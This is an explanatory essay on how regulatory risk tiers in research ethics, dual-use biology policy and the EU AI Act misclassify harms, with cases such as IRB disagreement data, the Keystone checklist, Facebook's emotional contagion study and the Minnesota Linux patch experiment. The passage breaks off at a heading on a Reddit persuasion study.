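# How risk categories misclassify new harms in research ethics, dual-use research and AI regulation

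## What is a risk tier, and how can it be wrong?

A risk tier is a category that determines which duties apply to the activities a rule assigns to it. Regulators use tiers when there is more activity than they can examine closely. In the United States, the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, separates studies that need little or no ethics review from those that a full committee must discuss. US policy on dual-use research, meaning life sciences work whose results could be misused to do serious harm, requires extra scrutiny of a small set of experiments and, since July 2026, denies federal money to the most dangerous of them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses of artificial intelligence, imposes heavy duties on others and places few or no duties on the rest.

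The people who do this sorting cannot observe danger, so they rely on proxies. A proxy is an observable feature that a rule uses in place of danger, such as a named pathogen, a sector of use or an amount of computation. An ethics committee reads a study protocol, a funding agency reads the name of a microbe in a grant application, and a software company considers what its customers will use the product for. Relying on proxies leads reviewers to burden some harmless work and let some harmful work through. This problem is worst with a novel harm, meaning a harm, or a route to harm, that the people who wrote the categories did not have in mind.

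### Why regulators sort by tier

Regulators usually have less time and money than their work requires. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, where policy makers saw a crisis of over-regulation and wanted to concentrate effort where it was most needed and interfere less with lower-risk firms. Fry takes from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin a list of five tasks in any such system. The regulator must decide to whom or what a risk exists, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and allocate staff and money according to those categories. The first two tasks require value judgments about whose harm counts and how much of it to tolerate, and the regulator makes these judgments before measuring any risk.

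Australian research ethics matches the burden of review to the risk of the study. *Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews* explains that the country's national statement grades foreseeable risks as inconvenience (such as filling in a form), discomfort or harm. An institution may exempt a study from ethics review if the study risks nothing worse than inconvenience and uses existing records that identify nobody.

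Tiers also make decisions easier. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, contrasts a police officer who may cite anyone driving above fifty-five miles per hour with an officer whose only instruction is to "ensure safe driving". The first officer needs only a speed reading, while the second has to judge whether each car is being driven safely. A fixed limit also lets drivers know in advance whether they could be cited. Schauer thinks that writers on law often overstate this predictability, and he puts more weight on how rules divide power. When a legislature sets the speed limit, it decides what speed is dangerous instead of leaving that decision to the officer.

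The EU AI Act appears to try to sort systems by risk directly rather than by a proxy, since it defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no method for calculating risk in either the Act's impact assessment or the European Commission's later guidelines. The level of risk also depends on whether it is measured per use or across many uses. If one chatbot conversation in a million does serious harm and the chatbot holds ten million conversations a year, the harm is very unlikely in any one conversation but happens about ten times a year. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about social media, where a single post may affect a reader's mental health only slightly but many posts together may affect it a great deal. In practice the Act relies on criteria that people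 can look up, chiefly a list of sensitive sectors and uses.

The new US policy on life sciences research classifies work by a closer proxy for danger than earlier policy did. Earlier policy used list-based classification, which sorts activities by whether they involve an item on a fixed list. FASEB's *Washington Update*, the newsletter of a federation of biology societies, describes the change to outcome-based classification, which sorts activities by their expected results, whatever materials or methods they use. The category of potentially dangerous work in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), from the federal health department's preparedness office, covers research that "could potentially result in" one of the named outcomes. A reviewer has to judge this from a proposal, before anyone has run the experiment, so the proxy is the reviewer's forecast.

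### Four kinds of error

The minimum driving age, which Schauer puts at sixteen, illustrates both ways a tier can be wrong. Over-inclusion means placing an activity in a stricter tier than its risk warrants, as when a careful fifteen-year-old is not allowed to drive. Under-inclusion means placing it in a tier that is too lax, as when a reckless seventeen-year-old gets a licence.

If a twelve-year-old rides an electric bicycle as fast as a moped, but the statute covers only motor vehicles and its definition excludes such bicycles, nobody checks the rider's age. This is scope exclusion, a form of under-inclusion in which an activity is never classified because it falls outside the rule's definitions. If the definition is vague, one officer may call the bicycle a moped and stop the child, while another considers it a bicycle and does nothing. This is inconsistent classification, in which different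 reviewers put the same activity in different tiers. At least one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

Such disagreement is well documented in research ethics. Under the Common Rule, much depends on whether a study poses minimal risk, meaning harm no more likely or serious than in daily life or routine examinations. The institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on human subjects at a US institution, decides whether a study meets that definition. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* points out that the regulations deliberately leave the threshold undefined and let each board decide. Judgements therefore vary between boards. In *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk*, one member of a panel of IRB experts said that a study using only databases of sensitive,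 identifiable information might exceed minimal risk at a conservative institution and fall within it elsewhere.

Clearer drafting would reduce that kind of disagreement, but it would not remove over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Schauer's account of rules explains why. The justification for the driving age is that only responsible people should drive, but age matches responsibility only roughly. Officials can treat the age limit as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever the justification points the other way, or they can treat it as entrenched and follow it even where it gives the wrong answer. For Schauer, a rule exists only to the extent that officials treat it as entrenched. Someone who drops the age limit for every responsible fifteen-year-old is applying the justification instead of the rule. Having a rule therefore means accepting some wrong answers. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book *Playing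 by the Rules* (1991), notes that on this view such errors do not make a rule defective, but they do raise the question of whether to keep or revise it.

A rule's errors can be worth accepting, because officials who use their own discretion make mistakes too. Schauer asks whether it would be immoral to prefer a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand to one that produces ten. Any of the six may look absurd when it comes to light, but the procedure is still better. The comparison needs real error rates, and it leaves open whether standards applied case by case would do better in a given field. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between rules and standards as a matter of economics.

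Over-inclusion is also easier to excuse in individual cases. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a sign saying "No dogs allowed". Letting in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and few would object. Turning away a bear or a pig extends the rule to animals it doesn't cover, which looks like a larger claim of authority. Schauer adds that this intuition depends on a debatable view about which official mistakes are worse. Still, it suggests why a committee may feel free to excuse a harmless study but hesitate to apply its rules to a harmful one that no category covers.

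### What the errors cost

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 projects, of which 20 would do harm if they went ahead without close review. The funder's proxy puts 110 projects in the strict tier, including 12 of the harmful ones. The tier therefore misses 8 harmful projects, and 98 of the 110 projects in it are harmless.

The proxy is still fairly good, because about 11 per cent of the projects in the strict tier are harmful, compared with less than 1 per cent of the 890 outside it. But when harmful projects are rare, most of the projects that even an informative proxy puts in the strict tier will be harmless.

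The funder now considers widening the tier by 200 projects, which would catch 4 more harmful ones. If each review costs 1 unit, including delay, and always prevents the harm, the extra reviews cost 200 units and prevent 4 harms, or 50 units per harm. Widening is therefore worthwhile only if a missed harm costs more than 50 units. The average for the whole widened tier is much lower, about 19 units per harm, because it costs 310 units and prevents 16 harms. A funder who relied on that average would widen the tier even if each harm cost only 25 units, and would spend 200 units to prevent 100 units of harm.

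Review often fails to prevent harm, which raises the threshold to 50 units divided by the share of harms that it prevents. If review prevents half of the harms that reach it, the 200 extra reviews stop 2 harms, and stopping each one must be worth more than 100 units. If it prevents one in five, the threshold is 250 units.

A heavier load may also make reviewers less effective. If a committee prevents 90 per cent of harms when it reads 110 projects and 70 per cent when it reads 310, it prevents an average of 10.8 harms before the widening and 11.2 after. The extra 200 units therefore prevent 0.4 more harms, a rate of 500 units per additional harm prevented. If the success rate fell below 67.5 per cent, the larger tier would prevent fewer harms than the smaller one.

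The calculation treats all harms as equally bad, but a pandemic would be far worse than any plausible burden of paperwork. A wide tier can therefore make sense for research on dangerous pathogens, even when most of the research in it is harmless. A tier that wide would be hard to defend for questionnaires. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act follows a similar logic, in which severity comes first and low probability can then move a system to a lighter tier. Multiplying probability by severity from the start could leave an extreme but unlikely harm in the bottom tier.

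Real regulators also don't know the figure of 20. Researchers whose harmless projects are placed in the strict tier know about the placement and complain. The 8 missed projects attract no attention until something goes wrong, and possibly not even then, so regulators will tend to hear far more about over-inclusion than under-inclusion.

### Why a novel harm gets through

A proxy that used to track danger may stop doing so. Schauer's example is the constitutional right to a jury in federal civil suits over more than twenty dollars, a significant sum in 1791 but a threshold that now excludes almost no suits. Lists of microbes can also become outdated. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the US policy of 2012 gave particular scrutiny to a project only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could be expected to produce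 one of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible. An experiment that made an unlisted microbe more transmissible therefore still fell into the lax tier. According to *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification using annotated sequences*, the 15 names came from an existing federal register of high-consequence threats, and in 2022 federal officials began to examine whether the approach was adequate for future threats.

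The parties whose work is under review can also weaken the link between a proxy and the risk it stands for, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". For example, a company that gathers little data about its product will observe little harm, and under one interpretation of probability, a harm that nobody has observed has a probability of zero.

Other activities fall outside the rule's definitions, so the proxy is never applied to them. *Ethics review of big data research* gives the example of projects that use anonymised data. If researchers cannot trace the data back to individuals, the Common Rule does not treat the work as research on human subjects, and an IRB may never see it, however large the dataset or sensitive the conclusions. Moving the line between minimal and greater risk would not bring such a project under review.

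A study can also fit the definitions and be carefully reviewed, yet harm someone the rule does not count. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* discusses studies in which participants carry cameras, microphones or location trackers. One Latino participant worried that a GPS device could create legal risk for undocumented people travelling with the person who wore it. Those companions do not meet the definition of a human subject, so an IRB may leave their interests out of its assessment. The omission is not limited to tracking devices. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* sets out the usual ethical requirement that benefits to subjects or to society outweigh the risks to subjects, which counts benefits to society but not risks to it.

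Regulators can fix an outdated proxy by updating it and a narrow definition by redrafting it, but neither change will protect bystanders until regulators decide that harm to bystanders matters.

### The three fields compared

The fields differ most in who does the sorting. The AI Act relies heavily on self-classification, in which the researcher or company sorts its own activity. A provider whose system falls within one of the Act's sensitive areas may still take it out of the high-risk tier if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. In US life sciences, by contrast, federal funders control the money, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announces independent assessments for some projects in addition to the funding ban. The table gives the 2012 and 2026 dual-use policies separate rows because their proxies differ.

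| Field and rule | What is sorted | Who sorts | Proxy | What follows from the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subjects research: Common Rule | Studies involving living people or their identifiable data | The IRB, or staff whom the institution appoints | Minimal risk, together with lists of study types | Exemption, a quicker review, or review by the full committee |
| Dual-use research: 2012 policy | Federally funded life sciences projects | The funding agency; institutions joined in under a 2014 policy | 15 listed agents and toxins combined with seven experimental effects | Risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk; possible refusal of funds |
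| Dual-use research: July 2026 policy | Life sciences research, above all federally funded work | Institutions and federal funders, with independent assessment of some projects | Seven forecast outcomes and a test of societal consequences | No federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research; enhanced review for potential cases |
| Artificial intelligence: EU AI Act | AI systems and general-purpose models | Largely the provider or deployer, using criteria in the Act | Type of product or intended use; for general-purpose models, mainly training computation | Prohibition, mandatory requirements, or few or no duties; extra duties for models with systemic risk |

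## How does human subjects review sort studies, and what does it catch needlessly?

To decide how closely to examine a study, an institution that applies the Common Rule asks whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects and whether it is exempt. If it is not exempt, the institution asks whether the board can expedite its review or the full committee must meet. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rule within the federal health department, publishes these questions as flow charts in its *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts*. The charts carry a caution that they are "necessarily generalizations", so boards must settle the awkward cases themselves.

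### One survey, from classroom to committee

Whether a study needs human subjects review depends heavily on its purpose, because the rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The National Academies' *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Review* (2003) gives the example of students in a politics course who survey their neighbours about a public policy. If the survey only teaches method, it is not research and the board has no role. If the students hope to learn something general about the policy, the same survey is research. It also becomes research if the instructor decides after the interviews that the answers are good enough to publish, even though the neighbours were asked the same questions. Many institutions avoid having to make this distinction by asking to see everything. The National Academies checked the websites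 of 47 major research institutions and found that 75 per cent made students submit every undergraduate project.

A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information or gathers data by intervening or interacting with them. Neighbours questioned about world events qualify because their answers reveal their own attitudes. An employee who tells an economist how many patents the company filed does not qualify, because the study is about the company. According to Merrimack College's *The Common Rule*, the 2018 revision of the rule clarified the wording of this definition without changing its substance.

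Exemption depends on a list of study types. Under Campbell University's *Exempt Category Decision Flowcharts* (2019), a survey study is exempt if it uses only educational tests, surveys, interviews or observation of public behaviour, does not target prisoners, and records answers in a form that does not readily identify anyone. The reviewer does not have to estimate risk at any step. The National Academies point out that the rule never limits exemption to minimal-risk research and that some exempt studies can do harm, although most of the listed types are plainly meant to be harmless.

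Researchers may not exempt their own studies and must submit them for a decision. However, the National Academies cite a 1995 survey in which a third of boards routinely accepted the researcher's own declaration that a study was eligible for exemption.

If the students' survey is not exempt, the board may expedite it, meaning the chair or an experienced member reviews it without a meeting. To qualify, the study must pose no more than minimal risk and fit a federal list of eligible procedures. The full committee reviews everything else.

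### Minimal risk and the extra tier for children

The minimal-risk threshold is based on the harm and discomfort of daily life and of routine physical or psychological examinations. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) quotes the bioethicist Loretta Kopelman's complaint that the comparison with daily life explains something obscure with something more obscure, since few people know how risky daily life is.

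The definition also leaves open whose daily life counts. In 1977 a national commission proposed the daily lives of healthy children as the benchmark. The regulators dropped the word "healthy" in 1981, and their preamble referred to the daily life of the research subjects. On that reading, a board could approve a dangerous study as minimal risk if the subjects were children from a dangerous neighbourhood, or sick children used to painful procedures. The Institute of Medicine rejects this reading, as several earlier advisory groups did, and ties the standard to healthy children.

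For children, the threshold affects whether a study may happen, as well as who reviews it. A board may approve paediatric research that offers the child a prospect of direct benefit, provided that the benefit justifies the risk. Without that prospect, the research must normally pose no more than minimal risk. A board may allow a "minor increase over minimal risk", but only for children who have a disorder or condition, and only if the study should yield vital knowledge about it. If a study without direct benefit poses more risk than that, a local board cannot approve it, and the researchers need permission from the federal health secretary or, for research that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, its commissioner. Minimal risk is defined by comparison with daily life, but the regulations give no similar benchmark for a "minor increase".

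### How far boards disagree

For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned the chairs of IRBs that reviewed paediatric research. They reached 188 of 224 eligible chairs (84 per cent) between May and August 2002. Each chair sorted a set of procedures into the federal risk tiers, mostly on the assumption that researchers would perform them on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. The table gives the main results. "Don't know" answers account for most of the remainder in each row.

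| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Magnetic resonance imaging, no sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography, a test of muscles and nerves | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |
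| Lumbar puncture with sedation | 3% | 12% | 82% |

The chairs largely agreed about the blood draw and the lumbar puncture, and they split over the procedures in between. For the allergy test, 66 per cent chose a tier in which a board could approve the research without any benefit to the child, while 27 per cent chose the tier in which it could not. (A minor increase would still require a disorder or condition, so a study of healthy children could not use that tier.)

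About 91 per cent of the chairs described themselves as very or moderately familiar with the paediatric regulations, and 62 per cent said they relied on the federal definition of minimal risk "a great deal", so unfamiliarity with the rules is not an obvious explanation. Chairs who relied on the definition were more likely to rate several procedures, including the blood draw, as risky.

The survey also found that chairs disagreed about what counts as a direct benefit, and counting one can move a study into a laxer tier. Sixty per cent would count extra psychological counselling even if the research did not need it, and 10 per cent would count payment, contrary to federal guidance. A researcher could therefore make a risky study approvable by adding counselling, without making the experiment any safer.

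The chairs made these judgements quickly, by telephone, about procedures described without context. The Institute of Medicine thought that they might have agreed more over real protocols, and that some may have reported what they believed others thought. But a survey of paediatric researchers and department heads published in 1981 had found a similar spread. Fourteen per cent of them rated puncturing an infant's eardrum to draw fluid as minimal risk or less, 46 per cent as a minor increase over minimal risk, and 40 per cent as more than that.

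Trials run at several sites show how different boards sort the same real protocol. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* (Sarpel, Hopkins and colleagues, 2013) compared the decisions of seven medical schools on the WISE trial, which tested different designs of online lessons for surgery students. New York University's board, which saw the protocol first, gave it full review. Of the other six, four expedited it and two exempted it. Two boards picked at random from the seven would have chosen different tiers two times out of three. One board required students to sign a paper consent form in addition to the online one. Sarpel and colleagues cite an earlier education study in which four of six medical schools expedited a single protocol and two sent it to the full board.

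Boards sometimes agree more than this. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes how 14 hospitals handled a study in which nurses used pocket cards to record small operational failures during their shifts. Twelve hospitals obtained expedited approval and two went to a full board. One of the 12 had accepted the coordinating university's approval, so 13 boards decided for themselves, and any two of them picked at random would disagree a little over a quarter of the time. The coordinators had sent every site a template application that the university's own board had already approved, and Patel and colleagues credit these materials for much of the similarity. But they had only one low-risk study and no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the agreement came from the templates and how much from the study being easy to classify.

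*Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports more recent figures from the PARITY study in lower- and middle-income countries. Of its 62 sites, 47 required full board review. The sites worked under different national laws, which may have required full review at some of them.

Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review of the empirical literature on IRBs found repeated evidence of such variation but little on whether IRBs protect participants. A 2023 US Government Accountability Office report still called, in its title, for work to "examine effectiveness". Without evidence on effectiveness, nobody can say what share of harms review prevents, and the value of putting more studies in a strict tier depends on that share.

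### Is some of the variation legitimate?

The National Academies explain that review was decentralised so that communities could contribute and boards could respond to local norms. Leaked answers to a survey about sex might do far more damage in a small religious town than in a large city, so two boards could reasonably put the same questionnaire in different tiers. In *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, 8 of 20 expert panellists favoured letting studies of unique ethnic or religious groups opt out of the requirement to use one board for all sites.

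The National Academies accept the case for local input but doubt that community norms explain the wide differences in how boards exempt and expedite research. The other studies mostly support that doubt. Shah and colleagues asked every chair about the same healthy child, and the physical risk of a skin prick depends little on where the child lives. In the WISE trial, the organisers sent the invitations and local teachers never learned who had agreed to take part, so a board had little reason to worry that teachers at its own school would put pressure on students.

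Federal policy has since made this kind of disagreement less visible. Winthrop University's *IRB Review Process Final Rule* (2019) explains that most federally funded studies at several US sites must now use a single board. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) set January 2020 as the date for compliance. Using one board prevents conflicting decisions across sites, but if that board is too cautious, every site is affected. The change has not always ended local review, and *Lessons learned from the conduct of inpatient clinical trials in a pandemic* reports that the mandate led to duplicate work at some sites.

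### Review that the risk does not warrant

The clearest evidence of needless review concerns studies that boards could have exempted or expedited under the existing rule. In the 1995 survey, 35 per cent of boards reported never granting an exemption. By late 2002 the figure seemed lower, with 9 per cent of the 47 institutions either refusing exemptions on their websites or not mentioning them. Some boards sent research to the full committee even when they agreed that it posed minimal risk. The National Academies concluded that this wasted time boards needed for riskier work and sometimes led them to demand changes that weakened a study without protecting anyone. However, they had only anecdotal evidence that boards overestimated a study's risks. They also suspected a few boards of reviewing too lightly, because those boards almost never held a full review.

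Vague categories may encourage this caution. In the same survey, 75 per cent of boards normally expedited minimal-risk studies that collected nail and hair clippings, which the federal list names specifically. Only 26 per cent did so for minimal-risk studies of drugs or devices, a much broader category. A board may also have a sensible reason to look at an exempt study. In an example from the National Academies, a telephone survey collects nothing sensitive, but the board might still want to check that the interviewer's script gives people enough information to consent.

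Sarpel and colleagues also held focus groups with 35 students from six of the seven schools. The students saw little risk in the trial beyond the time it took, about three hours over a clerkship of 8 to 12 weeks, and some were insulted by the idea that they were vulnerable. Students who felt pressured to join the trial might not have volunteered for the focus groups. But the groups included students who had dropped out of the trial, and only about a fifth of those who consented to it completed every test, which suggests that students felt free to stop.

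How much ethics review burdens research is uncertain. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a 2011 review of the evidence, concluded that the burden was real but that the studies were too limited to measure it. It made an exception for research at many sites, where it judged review by several local boards likely to be burdensome.

It is harder to establish whether boards misjudge the risks as well as the procedure, because that requires figures for the risks of daily life. Shah and colleagues put a child's risk of dying on a rush-hour car trip across town at about 1 in 100,000, the same as in their hypothetical drug study, and inferred that the 59 per cent of chairs who found the study too risky were mistaken. Their figure for car trips is too high to believe, because a child who made two such trips on each of 200 school days would have a 1 in 250 chance of dying on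 the road every year. Wendler and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifying the Federal Minimal Risk Standard*, put the risk of death on a car trip below one in a million. By that estimate, the drug study was more than ten times as dangerous as the drive, and the 59 per cent had a good case for finding it too risky.

Wendler and colleagues argued that daily life is riskier than boards assume. California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees* summarises a newspaper account of their work. It reports that children's risk of going to hospital with an injury is as high as 1 in 250, while boards routinely reject experiments with much lower risks. It also gives a teenager's daily risk of accidental death as 1 in 100,000, which cannot be right, because it would mean that about 1 in 55 teenagers die in accidents between the ages of 15 and 19. The comparison is more persuasive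 for injuries, because children often get hurt playing sport.

Even so, a board may have good reason to allow less risk in a study than children face in a football match. Children play football because they enjoy it, whereas a study without direct benefit exposes them to risk for the sake of others. Wendler and colleagues themselves proposed alternatives to the federal standard, including one that would leave dangerous activities such as sport out of the comparison and another that would use the risks people accept in charitable activities as the benchmark.

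### The Keystone checklist

The best-known dispute over needless review concerned the Keystone project, in which researchers at Johns Hopkins University worked with the Michigan Health and Hospital Association to prevent infections in intensive care. The project introduced a checklist of proven precautions, such as washing hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. More than 100 intensive-care units took part and cut their average rate of catheter-related bloodstream infections by 66 per cent, O'Reilly (2008) reported in *American Medical News*.

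After a written complaint, OHRP (2007) examined how the project had passed review and found that the people involved had classified it in several incompatible ways. The Michigan side was classified as quality improvement, not research. The lead researcher had asked for one exemption, and the Johns Hopkins board had granted another. The exemption it granted was meant for studies of existing records, but the hospitals collected the data only after the board had received the application. The cover page of the federal grant application described the project as non-exempt research on human subjects.

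OHRP agreed with the cover page because the researchers had set out hypotheses, changed care to test them and published the results. It concluded that the project needed IRB review and that both patients and staff were subjects, whose consent the rule required unless an IRB waived it.

In late 2007 OHRP told the Michigan hospitals to stop collecting data until they had IRB approval. The surgeon Atul Gawande criticised the decision sharply in *The New York Times*. Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* quotes his claim that Johns Hopkins had to halt the whole programme in Michigan and its plans for two other states. O'Reilly describes a narrower order that applied to the data, and OHRP's later correspondence mentions only data collection and staff surveys. If the narrower account is right, the hospitals could keep using the checklist but could not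 measure its results.

OHRP closed the case in February 2008 without withdrawing its finding about the original study, though many people took the closure as a reversal. OHRP (2008) reasoned that the checklist had become standard care in Michigan and that Johns Hopkins now received only de-identified data, so the hospitals were no longer doing human subjects research. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review, in which a single reviewer can approve a study, and for a waiver of patient consent. OHRP's acting director, Ivor Pritchard, said when announcing the outcome that the regulations "provide great flexibility and should not have inhibited this activity".

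Hospitals appear to have become more cautious instead. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the case had greatly changed how people viewed quality improvement, and remembered OHRP as demanding full IRB approval with patient consent.

Johns Hopkins then asked how the rule would apply if it helped hospitals in other states adopt the same programme. OHRP's *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008) assesses each part of the plan separately. Using the checklist was not research, because the hospitals wanted only to improve care. Analysing their infection rates was research, but it involved no human subjects because the totals identified nobody. The staff surveys did involve human subjects but were exempt because they were anonymous. The nurses in Patel and colleagues' study also reported operational failures anonymously, yet none of the 14 hospitals treated that study as exempt. Unless something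 else about the study ruled out exemption, even the boards that agreed with one another may have chosen too strict a tier.

OHRP considered its answer consistent with its earlier finding because the test was whether a hospital had introduced or altered the programme to answer a research question. The test exists because a researcher who changes treatment to learn something may not choose what is best for the patient. But a programme's purpose is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The same five-part programme was research in Michigan in 2004 and ordinary care elsewhere in 2008, with much the same physical risk to a patient with a catheter. A hospital that introduced an untested checklist solely to improve its own care would not have needed an IRB's approval.

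## What does human subjects review miss?

Even work that is clearly research, including some that harms people, can go ahead with little or no ethics review. Three parts of the Common Rule allow this: its definition of a human subject, its exemption for the reuse of existing data, and its instruction about which risks a review board may consider.

### The three gates

People become human subjects when a researcher intervenes or interacts with them, or uses identifiable private information about them. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. Researchers who only handle data neither intervene nor interact, so their work involves human subjects only if the data are both identifiable and private. Information is identifiable if the investigator could readily work out whose it is. It is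 private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was watching, or supplied it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public. If the data fail either test, the people behind them are not human subjects and the study falls outside the Common Rule's scope.

A study with human subjects may still be exempt. The exemption at 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4) covers secondary research, which reuses information that someone collected for another purpose. It applies if the information is publicly available, even with names attached, or if the investigator records it in a form that does not readily identify anyone and promises not to contact or re-identify the people in it. Two other provisions cover health data under federal privacy rules and certain data that the government already holds.

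If a study reaches a board, 46.111(a)(2) requires the board to compare the risks to subjects with the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study. Under the same provision, the board should not count among the risks "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy.

Suppose a team copies a million public profile photographs to train software that guesses a person's ethnicity. Because people posted the photographs for anyone to see, the institution may decide that they are not private and that the study has no human subjects. If it decides otherwise, the study is still exempt because the photographs are publicly available. If a cautious board reviews the study anyway, it can ask how the team will store the photographs. The worst foreseeable harm is that a police force will use the software against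 a minority, but under the rule, the board must not count the effects of applying the knowledge gained as risks of the research.

### AI research and the exemption for existing data

The US health secretary's advisory committee on human research protections (SACHRP) explained why AI projects so often qualify for the exemption in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). They commonly reuse medical records or social media posts that were not collected for research, and such reuse is often exempt. The committee thought this approach was "not necessarily wrong", but that officials had devised it before such projects were common. It concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses.

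The trouble is partly that identifiability has become a worse proxy. It worked reasonably well when researchers analysed each dataset on its own, but combining several datasets may let someone name people whom no single dataset identifies. Software can also infer private facts that people never disclosed. SACHRP asked whether researchers could in effect create "virtual subjects" this way and study them without following the rules. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, and in 2022 the committee called that review overdue.

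The committee rejected two arguments that would have let even more research avoid review. The first was that photographs scraped from websites are not "about" the people in them if the researcher wants to learn only about faces in general. The committee replied that the regulation was never meant to include such a test. The second was that collecting data to train or check an algorithm is not research. The committee accepted this only for an algorithm that its makers will never apply beyond the original data. It compared any other algorithm to a new diagnostic test, which needs the same oversight whether it uses blood or data.

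Repealing the exemption would achieve little by itself. SACHRP expected boards to rate most of the newly covered studies as minimal risk, expedite them and waive consent, because collecting and using data is now part of everyday life. This is a general weakness of the daily-life benchmark, because once companies do something to everyone, a study that does the same thing counts as minimal risk, even if the practice is no safer than when it was rare.

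### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The editor of a 2014 psychology paper relied on much the same reasoning. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another, and it hid posts at random from control groups. Each targeted post had between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook wrote the paper with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University during the experiment.

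Cornell's board did not review the experiment, and the public explanations collected in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) do not match. According to Cornell, Facebook had done the research independently and Hancock saw only results, so he "was not directly engaged in human research". Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, understood that the board had approved the study as a "pre-existing dataset". She also reported the argument that the experiment fitted users' everyday experience because Facebook filters feeds all the time.

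Neither explanation fits what happened. Changing what people see to study their reactions is an intervention, so the users would have been human subjects if Cornell's own staff had run the experiment. The paper credits Hancock and Guillory with helping to design the research, although Cornell described their early role as "initial discussions". If they helped to design the experiment, its data can hardly be called pre-existing.

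Facebook itself never reached any of the three gates. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) attached to the paper, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not stop academics from using them. But Verma was concerned that users might not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out. The paper had treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

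The measured effect was tiny, which supports the view that the experiment was harmless. But an average over hundreds of thousands of people is weak evidence of how the experiment affected users who were already depressed. A review board would have had good reason to ask about them.

### The flawed Linux patches

Computer scientists at the University of Minnesota tested people more directly. Developers of Linux, a free operating system, review proposed changes, called patches, before adding them to the kernel at its core. The researchers submitted deliberately flawed patches to see whether the reviewers would notice. TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel* reports that they did not ask the university's IRB for approval beforehand because they did not consider the project "human research". The board agreed when one of the researchers approached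 it after the controversy became public, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*.

The board decided that this study did not involve human subjects as defined. The best argument for that decision is that the researchers were studying a process, much as an economist who asks an employee about patents is studying the company. But the researchers also deceived particular reviewers and observed whether the deception worked, which looks like gathering information about people through interaction. The board's position depends on reading the words "about whom" in the definition narrowly, and SACHRP declined to read them that way in 2022 when it considered scraped photographs.

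Readers' comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, show why it is hard to define what counts as an experiment on humans. One reader objected that if this was such an experiment, then so was any ordinary patch that its author later described in a paper. Employers also send fake phishing emails to their staff without asking each person first. Another commenter, who had helped raise the original complaint with the conference that accepted the paper, replied that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm, and that researchers are not allowed to decide for themselves whether their experiments on people are ethical.

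The damage was mostly lost time and trust. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, the kernel developers' review found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux, so the experiment did not endanger the system's users. But the developers had to recheck the university's earlier contributions, and a commenter on LWN counted 85 people thanked in the final report for this work. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the computer science department apologised for the "concerns and extra work" the project had caused.

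### Zurich's persuasion experiment on Reddit

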